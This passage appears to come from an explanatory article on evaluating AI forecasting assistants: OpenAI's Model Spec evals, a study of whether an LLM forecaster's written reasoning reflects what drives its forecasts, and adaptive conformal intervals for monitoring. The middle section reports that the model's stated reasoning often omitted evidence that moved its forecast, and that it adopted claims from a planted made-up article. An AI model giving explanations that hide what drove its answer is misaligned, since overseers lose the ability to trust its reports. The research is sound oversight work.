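OpenAI uses a similar method to check its models against its *Model Spec*. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short test conversations covering 225 specific requirements. Each conversation has a note on what would count as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times from 1 to 7, using the *Model Spec* and the note, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as a pass. The pass rate was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

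The last two are too close to rank, since a two-point gap on 596 conversations is about one standard error. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they aren't weighted by importance or by how people use the models. The test is also far too coarse to show whether a model handles uncertainty well. It has fewer than three conversations per requirement, and they are simple everyday ones with no trick questions.

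The way OpenAI checked the marking is worth copying, though. For each conversation, the team wrote sample replies, had people label them as compliant or not, and confirmed that the automatic marks agreed with the labels. A developer could do the same with good and bad answers about pegs. But marking a single answer can't establish whether its probability is right. An assistant that says 11% when the evidence supports 40% could still get full marks, so the developer also needs the outcome scores.

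### Whether the written reasoning can be trusted

Reviewers often judge a forecast by the reasoning that comes with it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tests how well that reasoning reflects what drives the forecast. It mainly studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to answer open questions about future events and state its confidence in each answer.

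The team first trained *probes*, small programs that use a model's internal activity to estimate whether its answer will prove correct. The model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for the probe's estimates. When the model's stated confidence was about 93%, it was right 70% of the time. The probe was better calibrated but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For two other models, neither specially trained for forecasting, probes cut the calibration error from 0.287 to 0.054 and from 0.255 to 0.102.

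The probe's advantage over the model's stated confidence shrank on unfamiliar material. On questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage, the probe's error was 0.140, compared with 0.178 for stated confidence. Both the probe and the model learn from past outcomes, so a change in the underlying patterns could mislead both.

#### Removing the evidence

Next, the researchers removed one news article at a time from the prompt. In 460 of 1,303 cases, the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those 460, or 23%, the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance, so the article had apparently influenced the forecast without affecting the explanation.

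The 23% is a rough figure. Each probability was an average of only three answers, so some of the shifts may have been random. The team also measured changes in the reasoning by comparing words and characters, which can miss a small but important edit.

The model disclosed its use of planted evidence much more often. When the researchers added a made-up article, the model adopted its claims and cited it on 81% of questions, and adopted them without mentioning it on only 2.5%. This is reassuring about the model's honesty, but its judgement is alarming because it seemed to treat any plausible article as strong evidence.

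In a related experiment, a larger version of the model had to answer without reasoning first. On 67% of questions, it gave the same answer as when it reasoned, with almost the same confidence. Reasoning before answering raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. For these models, much of the forecast was settled before the explanation began. The result may not apply to larger systems that search for evidence as they reason.

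The importer can still use an explanation to check facts, such as whether reserves are 44 billion dollars, but it is weaker evidence of why the assistant said 11%. A developer can test that, even without access to the model's internals, by removing the reserve figures from the prompt and running the forecast again. If the reserves matter as much as the assistant said, the forecast should fall to about 4%. If it stays at 11%, something else produced it.

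### Monitoring the assistant in use

Testing before release can't cover regimes that don't exist yet, so the developer has to keep checking afterward. The simplest check is to count how often outcomes fall inside the stated intervals. With 20 independent forecasts and accurate 80% intervals, about four outcomes should fall outside. Eight or more will fall outside by luck only 3% of the time, so eight misses are a reasonable trigger for an investigation. But if the true coverage has dropped to 60%, a batch of 20 forecasts will trigger an investigation only 58% of the time.

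*Adaptive conformal inference* corrects the intervals automatically. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start from a method that sets an interval's width using the size of past errors. To miss 10% of outcomes, it uses a width that would have covered 90% of those errors. Their addition is to adjust the 10% after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

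Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, and $\alpha_t$ is the rate the method uses to set the interval's width at time $t$. $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and $\gamma$ controls how fast $\alpha_t$ adjusts. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which widens the next interval, while a hit raises it slightly, which narrows the next interval.

Suppose the target is 10%, $\gamma$ is 0.05 and past errors follow a bell curve. Then a regime change makes the errors larger:

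| Month | $\alpha_t$ | Interval, in standard deviations either side | Actual error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 1.64 | 2.0 | Miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | 1.92 | 2.3 | Miss |
| 3 | 0.010 | 2.58 | 2.1 | Hit |
| 4 | 0.015 | 2.43 | 1.8 | Hit |

A third miss in a row would have pushed $\alpha_t$ below zero, and the method would then have given an interval containing every possible value.

Gibbs and Candès used a much smaller $\gamma$ of 0.005 to forecast the daily volatility of 12 stocks. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, intervals without the adjustment failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adjusted ones stayed close to their target coverage. The adjusted intervals did well on all 12 stocks.

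The method's guarantee holds however the world changes. Starting from a 10% target, the miss rate over $T$ forecasts can differ from 10% by at most $(0.9 + \gamma)/(\gamma T)$. With $\gamma$ at 0.005, guaranteeing a miss rate within five percentage points of the target takes 3,620 forecasts, which is over 14 years of trading days or about 300 years of monthly data. With $\gamma$ at 0.05 it takes 380, still more than 30 years of monthly data, and the intervals fluctuate much more. Actual performance is usually far better than this worst case, but the guarantee is of little use to someone making monthly forecasts.

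It also covers only the average. Oancea points out that the long-run rate can be correct even when some periods have far too many misses and others too few. A method could miss half the outcomes in a crisis and offset those misses with needlessly wide intervals in the calm years afterwards.

The method's biggest weakness is that it reacts only after errors. For a 12-month forecast, the first miss appears a year after the assistant made the mistake. A currency peg is worse, because there are no misses until the day it breaks. With $\gamma$ at 0.005, 20 years of monthly hits would raise $\alpha_t$ from 10% to 22%, so the method would be less cautious by the time the peg broke.

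The developer should therefore monitor the causes as well as the errors, for example with an alert that prompts a new forecast when the central bank's monthly reserve losses jump.
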